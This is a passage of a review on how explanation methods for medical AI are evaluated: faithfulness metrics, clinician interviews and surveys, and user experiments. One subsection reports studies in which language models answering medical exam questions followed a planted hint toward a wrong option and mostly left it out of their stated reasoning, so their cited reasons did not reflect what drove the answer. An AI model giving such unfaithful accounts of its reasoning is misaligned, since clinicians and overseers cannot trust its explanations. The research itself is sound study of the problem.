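A low score is also hard to interpret. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether Grad-CAM had misrepresented a model that relied on the lesion or had correctly shown that the model relied on something else. Overlap measures plausibility, so it is evidence about the explanation method only if the model uses the same region as experts. For example, the heatmaps that exposed the side markers in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 models would have scored badly.

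Overlap is also weak on mammograms. The 2026 review for radiologists cites hit rates of 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.35 for Eigen-CAM and 0.30 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM designed for images with several separate objects. *Saliency-Bench*, a later general-purpose benchmark, provides annotated datasets and a standard evaluation procedure, which makes results easier to compare.

### Small changes to the input

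To test stability, a researcher adds a little noise to the input, computes the explanation again and compares the two explanations. If each is a ranked list of features, the researcher might use the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. If the top two of five features swap places, the correlation is 0.9.

Stability tests assume that the model treats similar inputs alike, which is not always true. A decision tree might split patients by whether their heart rate is above 110, then use different blood tests on each branch. When a patient's heart rate rises from 110 to 111, a faithful explanation should change, but a stability test would penalise the change. Checking that the risk score has stayed the same doesn't solve the problem, because both branches could give the same score from different blood tests.

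Rerunning a technique on the same input avoids this difficulty, since any difference must then come from the technique. LIME can fail this test because it samples randomly. Unequal class sizes may also make explanations less consistent. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) reports that Rai and colleagues (2025) found both SHAP and LIME became less consistent on British lung cancer data as class imbalance grew. Medical datasets are often imbalanced because most people in them don't have the disease.

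### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues, whose work the review for radiologists describes, tested heatmap methods for this. They computed a heatmap, replaced some of the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computed the heatmap again, repeating this until they had randomised the whole network. Several widely used methods produced similar heatmaps throughout because they were mostly responding to edges and textures in the image. On a chest X-ray, such a method might outline the heart and ribs convincingly even if the network has not learned to detect disease.

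The randomisation test depends on a good measure of similarity between heatmaps, because two maps can look alike to the eye even though they rank the pixels quite differently. The test is much better at rejecting methods than at ranking them. A program that coloured pixels at random would pass easily, because its heatmaps would change every time. A developer can therefore use the test as a minimum requirement, but it would be a mistake to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change.

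### Lymph node images: Grad-CAM++ or SHAP?

In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) found that overlap and deletion can rank different explanation methods highest for software that looks for spreading breast cancer. The study used 220,026 small image patches from stained lymph node slides at two Dutch hospitals. Three image networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB3, learned to detect tumour in the centre of a patch, with AUCs between 0.968 and 0.987.

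Da Silva compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SHAP and two versions of LIME. One LIME version averages the results of three ways of dividing the image into segments, and the other uses square grids. The overlap test used pathologists' outlines on 2,847 patches, and the deletion test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the image's average value in 100 steps.

| Method | Overlap (IoU), EfficientNetB3 | Deletion (AOPC), average of three networks | Seconds per patch |
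|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists on all three networks, while SHAP was the most faithful by both deletion and insertion. A slide typically yields between 10,000 and 50,000 patches, so Grad-CAM++ could explain a whole slide in 10 to 50 minutes on one graphics processor, while SHAP would take at least 39 hours. Da Silva suggests using Grad-CAM++ routinely and SHAP for selected uncertain patches, and presents this as a hypothesis for a clinical study.

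The size of these leads is less certain than the table suggests. Da Silva reports that Grad-CAM++ and SHAP did not differ significantly in overlap (p = 0.12), which is hard to reconcile with the reported 95% confidence intervals of 0.515 to 0.525 and 0.453 to 0.467. With 2,847 patches, a difference of 0.06 should be about ten standard errors, even on unfavourable assumptions. The significance tests covered only overlap, so SHAP's lead of 0.04 in the deletion test has no comparable check.

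The more accurate networks also had better overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 15 combinations of method and network. Da Silva takes this as indirect evidence that the networks learned real signs of disease. But the 15 combinations include only three networks, and Saporta and colleagues found an exception. Their model detected support devices accurately, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the Grad-CAM heatmaps for those devices had an IoU of only 0.163.

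The overlap scores also exclude tumour patches that the network missed, and heatmaps that highlighted almost nothing. This is reasonable for comparing methods under good conditions. But a pathologist may most need an explanation when the network is wrong, and the overlap scores don't cover those cases.

### When techniques disagree

Another approach is to check whether different techniques give the same explanation. Alalawi compared SHAP and LIME on five models that use age, sex and ten blood measurements to classify 615 people. Of these, 540 were blood donors, and the others had hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis linked to hepatitis C. For each combination of model and class, Alalawi counted how many of SHAP's top five features were also in LIME's top five.

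The number of shared features ranged from 1 to 4. It averaged 2.5 for logistic regression and 4.0 for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Two random selections of five features from twelve would share 2.1 on average, so the agreement for logistic regression was only slightly better than chance.

Low overlap doesn't prove either technique is wrong. Alalawi averaged the SHAP rankings over 50 people but computed each LIME ranking for a single representative patient, and a feature can matter little in general but a lot for one person. High overlap can also be misleading, because the count leaves out the direction of each feature's effect. For the representative cirrhosis patient, the liver enzyme GGT had a positive LIME weight in three models and a negative one in the other two.

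Alalawi also compared SHAP's feature rankings between models. The three tree-based models agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. Their correlations with a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a curved boundary, were only 0.52 to 0.57. All five models classified more than 94 percent of the test cases correctly, but they could do so in different ways, partly because the test set contained only 15 people with liver disease. The enzyme AST ranked first in every model, which makes it more credible that AST carries information about the disease. However, agreement between models is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because faithful explanations of models that work differently should also differ.

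The clinician still has to decide what to do when two heatmaps conflict. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises against choosing the one that fits her intuition, because she would be using the explanation to confirm what she already believed. It recommends consulting validation data and reporting large discrepancies to the vendor. Da Silva proposes showing a region with high confidence if at least two of three techniques highlight it. This would remove some quirks of individual techniques but not the faults they share. For example, if all three respond to edges in the tissue, those edges would still be shown with high confidence.

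### Written reasoning by language models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons language models give for their answers to medical questions affect those answers. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to choose an answer and list up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Blanking out a step's quotation changed the answer for only about 10 percent of the steps.

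This resembles the deletion test for heatmaps, but a heatmap scores every pixel, so the tester can delete pixels in order and watch a probability fall. A written rationale omits some facts and usually doesn't rank the others, and here the tester sees only whether the chosen answer changes. Facts in a case description also tend to support one another. One question describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and a model could use all three facts yet still reach the same diagnosis without one of them. Afolabi and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound on the influence of the stated reasons.

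They also argue that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, which would suggest that the reasoning often did not produce the answer. But the two rates have very different denominators. GPT-5, for example, started with 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. Accuracy fell after the deletions for all three models, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

Their other main experiment is more convincing because it can detect a cause that the stated reasons leave out, which deleting those reasons one by one cannot do. The researchers added a hint that a wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option between 74 and 85 percent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases.

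*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports a similar deletion test on six other models and 150 questions, in which 23.3 percent of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The proportion was lower for correct answers (21.2 percent) than for wrong ones (39.8 percent). The study attributes this difference to shortcuts that the models later rationalise. A simpler explanation is that a model will keep an answer supported by many facts when one of them is missing, while an uncertain model may change its answer on any rerun. Consistent with this, a smaller proportion of concepts changed the answer when removed on questions where the model gave the same answer every time (rank correlation −0.47).

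The study's worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, raises another doubt. Three of the five concepts the model cited count as necessary, but two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are diagnoses that do not appear in the printed case description, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, designed a test that handles both omitted causes and random variation. A second language model rewrites the question so that one concept, such as the patient's mental state, can no longer be determined. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and calculate two quantities for every concept. The causal effect, CE, is how much the distribution of answers shifts when the concept is missing. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is how often the explanations present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness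 on a question *x* is the correlation between them across all its concepts:

*F*(*x*) = corr(CE, EE)

A score near 1 means that the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answer, and a score near 0 means that whether it cites a concept is unrelated to that concept's effect. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores don't establish a ranking, because the 90% credible intervals overlap heavily (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude). Individual cases are more informative, such as a question about a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses to eat. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer (0.32). They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can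 still fail when concepts are correlated.

Studies also differ in what they mean by "faithful". *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) reports that between 91 and 96 percent of ChatGPT's explanations were faithful, in the sense of being true to the input text. This doesn't necessarily contradict the much lower figures from deletion tests, because a model could describe a patient's notes accurately and still base its answer on something else.

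### What a ranking licenses

A ranking justifies choosing one tested method over another when the model and data are similar and the measure reflects the intended purpose. A laboratory that wants to audit a network like da Silva's has a reason to try SHAP first. A radiology department can't assume that the same ranking applies to its own images, and would have to repeat the comparison on its own model. Grad-CAM++ ranked first for overlap on the lymph node patches and Grad-CAM ranked last, but Saporta and colleagues generally found Grad-CAM better than Grad-CAM++ on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM also had higher hit rates on mammograms.

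The tests can also screen methods before a user study. An auditor who wants to find out what a model learned can drop any method whose heatmaps stay the same after randomisation.

These tests cannot show whether an explanation is useful, because they do not measure what a user does with it. A heatmap that outlines a tumour perfectly adds nothing to a pathologist's diagnosis if she has already seen the tumour. If she has overlooked it, the heatmap could help her, but a blurry Grad-CAM map with an IoU of 0.38 might draw her attention to it just as well. If the network mistakes healthy tissue for tumour, a faithful heatmap could help her notice the error or persuade her to accept it. The deletion score would be the same either way, since it depends only on the network, the image and the heatmap. Da Silva therefore describes the results as technical evidence and says that a study with pathologists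 must come before any claim that the explanations are ready for clinical use.

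## Interviews and surveys of what clinicians need

A developer planning a study with pathologists first has to know what they need an explanation to do, but few developers ask. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies involving explainable AI. Almost half of the studies did not evaluate the explanations, and only 11 percent used feedback from healthcare professionals.

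Developers usually ask clinicians what they need through interviews, questionnaires and expert panels. In an interview, a clinician can bring up a need the developer never thought of, but few clinicians take part and their answers are hard to compare. Questionnaires produce comparable numbers, but only on the questions the developer chose. A panel can agree on a list of requirements, but the list is usually rather general. All three methods work better with a prototype, because clinicians can criticise an explanation they see on a screen more easily than one they have to imagine.

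### Fifteen interviews about a heart failure alarm

Haas and colleagues interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. In the finished system, a patch would measure substances in the patient's blood, and the cardiologist would get an alert when the predicted risk passed 67 percent. The patch was not ready, so the researchers trained a random forest on seven laboratory values from 118 hospital patients.

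Everyone saw the same patient, the same prediction and three explanations of it: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a two-condition rule from Anchors, a technique that looks for a few conditions that almost always keep the prediction the same, whatever the other measurements are. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each one. They then asked open questions based on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, an existing questionnaire, and sorted the answers into positive and negative remarks on each topic. The table gives the number of participants who made at least one positive remark, then the number who made at least one negative remark.

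| Topic | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the prediction | 14 / 1 | 12 / 2 | 10 / 4 |
| Completeness | 10 / 5 | 8 / 5 | 5 / 10 |
| Guidance on what to do | 12 / 3 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 3 |
| Usefulness for the clinician's goals | 10 / 4 | 10 / 5 | 11 / 2 |
| Knowing when to trust the model | 11 / 4 | 12 / 3 | 7 / 6 |

At the end, twelve of the fifteen participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked Anchors last. Participants liked SHAP's bar chart because they could take it in quickly. Ten also said that it agreed with their own clinical reasoning, which is praise for its plausibility. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it ranked highest on the chart.

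Anchors drew the fewest complaints about usefulness, although most participants ranked it last overall. With only fifteen participants, the differences between methods are small, and someone who makes no remark on a topic may still have an opinion. Still, clinicians seem to have preferred SHAP more for how easy it is to read than for what they could do with it.

Nine participants also spoke positively when the interviewers asked what they learned from SHAP about the accuracy of the prediction. This is worrying, because SHAP breaks down a wrong prediction in the same way as a right one. A doctor may catch an error if the chart shows a strange reason, but a wrong prediction can also come with a familiar reason.

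The interviews were most useful for finding faults in the explanations. Six people mistook the three counterfactuals, which were separate hypothetical scenarios, for successive measurements of one patient. The internist pointed out that doctors cannot influence NT-proBNP directly. A cardiologist worried that someone might give a transfusion because the table showed a lower risk with higher hemoglobin. The Anchors risk band of 67 to 100 percent was too wide to show which patient to attend to first. Participants also wanted SHAP to show normal ranges and changes over time, since a steep rise can matter more than a single value.

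Eight participants wanted some combination of the explanations. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend showing SHAP by default, with the others one click away. This is a reasonable design to try, but nobody in the study used it. One of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype, which may have made participants more polite about it.

### What a panel of experts agreed on

In a Delphi study, a panel rates a list of statements, the researchers revise the list, and the panel rates it again. *Explainable AI*, by Kyrimi and colleagues, used this method to list the attributes of a good explanation in health AI. The researchers took 21 attributes from the literature and recruited 39 people, mostly clinicians and AI developers, with a smaller group of theorists such as psychologists and philosophers. Participants rated the importance of each attribute from 1 to 7, and an attribute stayed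 on the list if more than 70 percent of participants rated it 5 or higher.

In the second round, the panel rated the definition quoted earlier, which describes an explanation as an output that assists the user to achieve a purpose. Some participants found it vague. The final version requires an explanation to give insights into how the model works and the reason for a particular output. The user's purpose moved to the list of attributes, where it ranked highest, with 97 percent rating it important that an explanation suit its purpose.

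The researchers called an attribute critical if at least 80 percent of the panel rated it 5 or higher. Comprehensibility (94 percent), communicating uncertainty (91 percent) and faithfulness (84 percent) met this threshold. Robustness (75 percent), interactivity (75 percent) and counterfactuals (66 percent) counted as desirable but not essential.

These labels are less firm than they look. Only 32 people took part in the second round, so the gap between faithfulness and robustness is just three votes. Causal explanations fell short of critical partly because participants, especially developers, thought them hard to produce, which has no bearing on whether a doctor needs them. No attribute in the second round scored low enough to count as unimportant, so the list gives developers who cannot provide everything little help in deciding what to leave out.

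The panel also chose between two explanations for each of two medical cases. Most participants picked the more comprehensible and informative one (88 percent in one case and 72 percent in the other). But they often asked for more interactivity, which they had rated as inessential when asked about it without a specific case. Some wanted a more visual format, suggested actions, or details of the training data, none of which was on the list. No patients took part, and none of the 17 invited regulators replied.

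### Turning a need into a test

A developer can test a stated need once she specifies who will do what, what she will measure, and what result would count as failure. Some of the panel's attributes are nearly testable, such as robustness, which stability tests already measure. But Kyrimi and colleagues define a "comprehensible" explanation as one that is clear and understandable to users, which is no easier to measure.

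Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, suggest that a developer first select the properties that matter for the intended use, look for existing ways to measure them, and identify those she can measure without asking users. She would then rank the rest by importance, because clinicians have little time, and check the selection against the goals of the study. Similar work produced the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, which draws on an Australian qualitative study and the literature and has 14 items, with suggested metrics.

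The remarks in the heart failure interviews could become tests like these:

| What clinicians said | Possible test |
|---|---|
| They have to decide quickly | Time taken to name the main drivers of the risk correctly |
| They mistook scenarios for a time series | Share of new users who can say what the rows of the table represent |
| Some counterfactuals were impossible or untreatable | Share of counterfactuals that change only treatable values, within agreed limits |
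| They want to know when to be wary | How much more often users accept right predictions than wrong ones |

Only the test of counterfactuals can run without users, but clinicians must still set the limits for plausible values. One cardiologist objected that a sodium level of 155 would be incompatible with life. Patients do survive that level, so a developer should not base the limit on one person's remark. Once several clinicians have agreed on a range, a computer can check thousands of counterfactuals against it, and methods can be compared on how well they meet this need.

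A single test can also misrepresent the need it is meant to measure. Anchors would probably do well on reading time, but ten of the fifteen participants thought its rule gave too little information. The developer would have to require a minimum amount of information as well as a time limit.

### Thirty-nine nurses and physicians compare three explanations

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used ratings to compare the same three forms of explanation. Their model, a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, follows 55 features over time to estimate the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The 39 participants came from two American academic health systems and included 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role.

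The researchers generated the explanations with one technique for each form:

- Integrated Gradients scored each measurement at each point in time against a typical patient. The chart showed the five features with the largest scores, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule.
- CoMTE produced the counterfactual. It searches for the smallest set of features whose readings it can replace with another patient's to bring the risk below the top 5 percent. In one example, it lowered the heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply, and raised the blood pressure.
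- Anchors produced the rule. In the same example, the patient would probably stay in the top 5 percent as long as her lactate was above 1.4, her breathing rate above 20 and her heart rate above 92, and she was receiving extra oxygen.

To make the five cases, the researchers took real patients from the top 5 percent of risk and altered some readings to raise the risk further. A clinician on the team confirmed that the altered cases were realistic and looked high-risk.

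For each case, participants saw a table of readings and ranked the five features that best indicated the danger. They then saw the three explanations in random order. After each one, they could revise their ranking, and they rated their agreement with statements about the explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
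| The explanation raised my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It improved my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution scored highest on every measure, but by modest margins. All the average ratings fell between neutral and "agree somewhat". After adjusting for factors such as role and order, Brown and colleagues estimated that attribution led on trust by 0.17 points over counterfactuals and 0.21 over rules. Both differences were statistically significant, and each is roughly equivalent to raising one rating in five by a single step.

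At the end of the survey, participants gave each form one overall rating. Attribution still had the highest averages, but its leads on trust and understanding were no longer significant. The loss of significance is weak evidence against a real difference, because each person gave one rating per form instead of five. The written comments favoured attribution more clearly. Of the 24 participants who commented on attribution, 15 were positive, compared with 4 of 23 for counterfactuals and 5 of 25 for rules.

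The changes to the ranking are the only measure of what participants did, and the design favored attribution on that measure. The task was to rank features, and an attribution is already a scored list of features. The attribution chart also contained everything that appeared in the other two explanations. It showed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for the counterfactual, so participants had more features to draw on when revising their top five. No one knew the correct ranking, so a change could have made it better or worse.

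Most participants wanted short explanations. Thirty of 39 preferred to see only the top few features of an attribution, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule. Eighteen of 39 wanted to see several types of explanation together, and seven of those wanted all three. Brown and colleagues conclude that systems should offer several types, with attribution as the main one. But fewer than half of the participants wanted to see several together, and each extra explanation takes time to read. It would make more sense to keep the types other than attribution optional, as Haas and colleagues suggest.

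### Nurses and physicians

Brown and colleagues also asked nurses and physicians, before and after the cases, how important explanations of a clinical model's predictions are. Nurses averaged 1.0 both times, while the physicians' average rose significantly from 1.50 to 1.89 (p = 0.017). The researchers hypothesize that physicians use explanations to reason about diagnosis and treatment, while nurses more often follow protocols that an explanation would not change. They cite earlier work in which physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly.

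If this is right, a hospital should consider different screens for the two professions, but the evidence is still weak. The researchers tested the change within each group, which does not establish that the two changes differ. They also found no significant effect of role on trust, understanding or influence. Nurses may therefore value explanations less without needing a different kind.

### Trust in five correct alarms

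The model had flagged all five patients as high-risk, and the clinician on the team agreed that they looked high-risk, so more trust was the right response in every case. An explanation that raised trust in any prediction, right or wrong, would have scored as well as one that helped clinicians recognise errors, so the ratings cannot be used to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Including a few false alarms, or dangerously ill patients whom the model had rated as low-risk, would have made the ratings much more informative. An earlier survey, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, warns that persuasive explanations of incorrect advice can foster unwarranted trust.

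The ratings of trust and understanding are also self-reports. Participants could be sure they understood the model and still be unable to predict what it would do. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such reports may not match objective measures.

They examined the explanations for face validity, which is closer to plausibility, and did not compare their faithfulness either. Faithfulness matters here because, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, Integrated Gradients may not show whether a slightly lower heart rate would reduce the score. The counterfactual at least describes a change known to bring the score below the threshold, yet most of the comments on it were negative.

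### What clinicians prefer, what they ask for and what helps them

The heart specialists preferred the SHAP chart and said they needed normal ranges and trends. Haas and colleagues did not test whether the chart or this information would help the specialists treat patients, and clinicians may be unable to tell by introspection.

Preferences still matter, because an explanation can't help if nobody opens it. They can guide which explanations to test first, but they can't replace testing. One danger is that clinicians may prefer explanations that tell them what they already believe. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 user studies in healthcare, 25 of which considered whether the content of an explanation matched what users expected. Some of these found that the match was related to users' trust, confidence and how useful they found the explanation.

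Stated needs are less tied to a particular display, but they can be incomplete, as the Delphi panel's request for interactivity shows. They can also conflict, as when the heart specialists wanted both a fuller picture and less to read. Only a test can show how much detail a busy doctor can use.

The studies in the review mostly examine how clinicians perceive an explanation. Understanding was the most common property, measured in 33 studies, followed by trust in about 30. More than half of the studies of understanding relied only on what users reported. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues stress that understanding an explanation is different from understanding the model. In one study they describe, experts could read the charts easily but did not learn how the model worked. Only one study measured whether the explanation correctly represented the model's reasoning.

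Two studies covered reliance, which the review defines narrowly as the user's willingness to hand control to the machine. Another ten, which the review counts separately, measured how far users changed their answers or agreed with the system. Those measures can show whether users relied on the AI appropriately only if researchers separate the cases where it was right from those where it was wrong.

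Twenty-three of the 82 studies compared users' answers with the truth, which gives the most direct evidence of whether the system as a whole helps. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers also need a group that sees the prediction without it. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues reviewed 42 evaluations by medical practitioners and found only two designed to make that comparison. In 24 of the 42, practitioners did proxy tasks, such as rating the quality of the explanation, instead of making decisions about patients. Most of the evaluations involved ten specialists or fewer. Twenty-one reported a positive effect, 15 of them without testing for statistical significance.

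## Experiments linking quality scores to human understanding

To test whether better-scoring explanations help people more, researchers have to score some explanations and then give people a task with right and wrong answers, because neither computed scores nor clinicians' ratings can show this. Most have used a correlational design, in which they take existing techniques, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, compute a score for each, and check whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones. A few have instead built explanations of different quality and randomly assigned people to them.

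Correlational results are hard to interpret because techniques differ in more than quality. Grad-CAM produces a smooth patch of colour, while LIME cuts the image into segments and highlights some of them. If people do better with Grad-CAM, its maps may be more faithful, or a patch may be easier to read. Cluttered maps can also hide the benefit of a more faithful technique. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that competing techniques often get similar scores, so any effect on people may be too small to detect. The correlational studies also used images, and people can often recognise what is in an image without an explanation.

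### Comparing existing heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw the network's label and its confidence, and most also saw either a heatmap or three similar training images. The researchers scored the heatmaps by their overlap with a box around the object, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. These scores correlated poorly with participants' accuracy.

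The heatmaps also made little difference. On a deliberately difficult mix of everyday photographs, participants were right 72.4 percent of the time without a heatmap, 72.6 percent with Grad-CAM, and 72.1 percent with a program that highlights the most noticeable object and ignores the network. With effects this small, it is hard to detect whether better heatmaps help more.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, addressed the question more directly by combining forward simulation with a faithfulness score. They recruited 1,150 people online and compared six techniques on three image tasks. Participants studied images with the network's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps. If the heatmaps had been visible during the test, people could have done well with one that merely gave away the answer.

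The table shows accuracy with three of the techniques and with a control heatmap that did not depend on the network. Colin and colleagues divided each result by the accuracy of people who had trained without heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
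| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The network in the husky task relied on the background, and Grad-CAM was the most useful technique for learning to predict the network's decisions. The plain gradient was among the least useful on that task but did as well as SmoothGrad on the leaf task. No technique helped with the foxes, which the network often confused.

Techniques with better deletion scores were no more useful, and were if anything slightly less so. Six techniques per task are too few to show that faithfulness makes explanations less useful, and Baer and colleagues suggest that the more faithful maps may also have been more complex. For the foxes, Colin and colleagues propose that a heatmap shows which part of an image the network used but not what it detected there, and the highlighted parts of the two foxes look much alike. A radiologist would have the same difficulty if a network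 distinguished two diseases by the texture of the same part of the lung.

The control heatmaps clearly gave little help, which fits the weak claim that an explanation below some minimum quality can't be useful. There is little evidence that they did harm, because the control group did slightly worse on two tasks and slightly better on the third. Colin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heatmap studies, repeats this. When people have to predict the model, an explanation unrelated to it can't help them. Random highlighting did help people spot deceptive hotel reviews in the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, but those people were judging the reviews rather than predicting the model.

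### Ratings, ability and metrics on the same heatmaps

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, evaluated the same techniques using a questionnaire, a test of what people could do, and computed metrics. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information technology to Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which traces positive signals backwards through a network to produce a map of fine edges. For each of 12 types of object, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps and estimated how often the network classified that type correctly. They then predicted whether it would classify each of six more photographs correctly.

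| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Share of highlighting on the object | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

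Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly among the three techniques. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than LIME and Guided Backpropagation, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics, including deletion. A developer would therefore choose Guided Backpropagation based on the metrics but Grad-CAM based on what people could do, and the questionnaire would not help her decide.

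Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its presentation. The photograph was clearly visible behind its heatmaps, faint behind LIME's, and absent behind Guided Backpropagation's. Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph directly above each map to reduce this problem, but participants still had to combine the two mentally. No group worked without heatmaps, so the study can't show that any of them helped. Participants got 37 to 40 percent of their predictions wrong, only moderately better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

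Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within one technique, people estimated the network's accuracy better for objects whose heatmaps scored better. Better deletion scores went with smaller errors for LIME and Guided Backpropagation. Contrary to expectation, less stable heatmaps also went with smaller errors for Grad-CAM and LIME. These results deserve little weight, because there were only 12 types of object and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between objects. The network's accuracy may be easier to guess for some objects than for others, regardless of the heatmaps. The two metrics for conciseness also ranked the three techniques in opposite orders, so the researchers may have misinterpreted which direction was better on one of them.

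### Setting correctness directly

Baer and colleagues describe three earlier experiments in which researchers controlled whether explanations were correct, for tasks such as identifying birds. Participants got either correct explanations or plainly wrong ones. The wrong ones made them less accurate, but this may have been because they lost trust in the AI rather than because they understood it less. Comparing correct explanations with plainly wrong ones also does little to help a developer choose between two techniques that are both mostly right.

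Baer and colleagues therefore varied correctness in steps. They generated curves of 200 points that wandered at random, and added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to 30 consecutive points in each. A simulated AI classified each curve by that feature alone. The random wandering also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't easily find the relevant one by eye. A heatmap over the curve showed where to look, but participants still had to see whether the highlighted part was a peak or a valley.

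The researchers made a heatmap less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70 percent correctness, 70 percent of the region covered the real feature and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch of the curve next to it. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike at every level, which removes the differences in appearance that confound comparisons of existing techniques.

All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one level. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy on the test.

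| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average test accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 percent correctness than at 100 percent, by 14.6 and 16.5 points respectively. It was also significantly lower at 70 percent than at 85 percent. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Accuracy was an estimated 6.6 points lower at 85 percent, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Baer and colleagues found no significant drop from 70 to 55 percent and could rule out a drop of 10 points, which would be two extra errors in 20.

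They interpret this as a threshold between 70 and 100 percent, below which losing more correctness does no further damage. A simpler explanation is that accuracy had almost reached chance. At 70 percent correctness, participants were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. It fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points in the two steps before that, which fits a steady decline about as well as a threshold.

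The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others scored close to chance. At 70 and 55 percent correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap.

The training results suggest why. Only the group shown fully correct heatmaps performed clearly above chance during training, and it did so by the seventh curve. Participants had to discover the rule from the heatmaps, and irrelevant stretches of curve in the shifted ones would have made it harder to see what the examples had in common. Someone who already knew to look for a peak or valley could probably still have found it in many of those shifted heatmaps.

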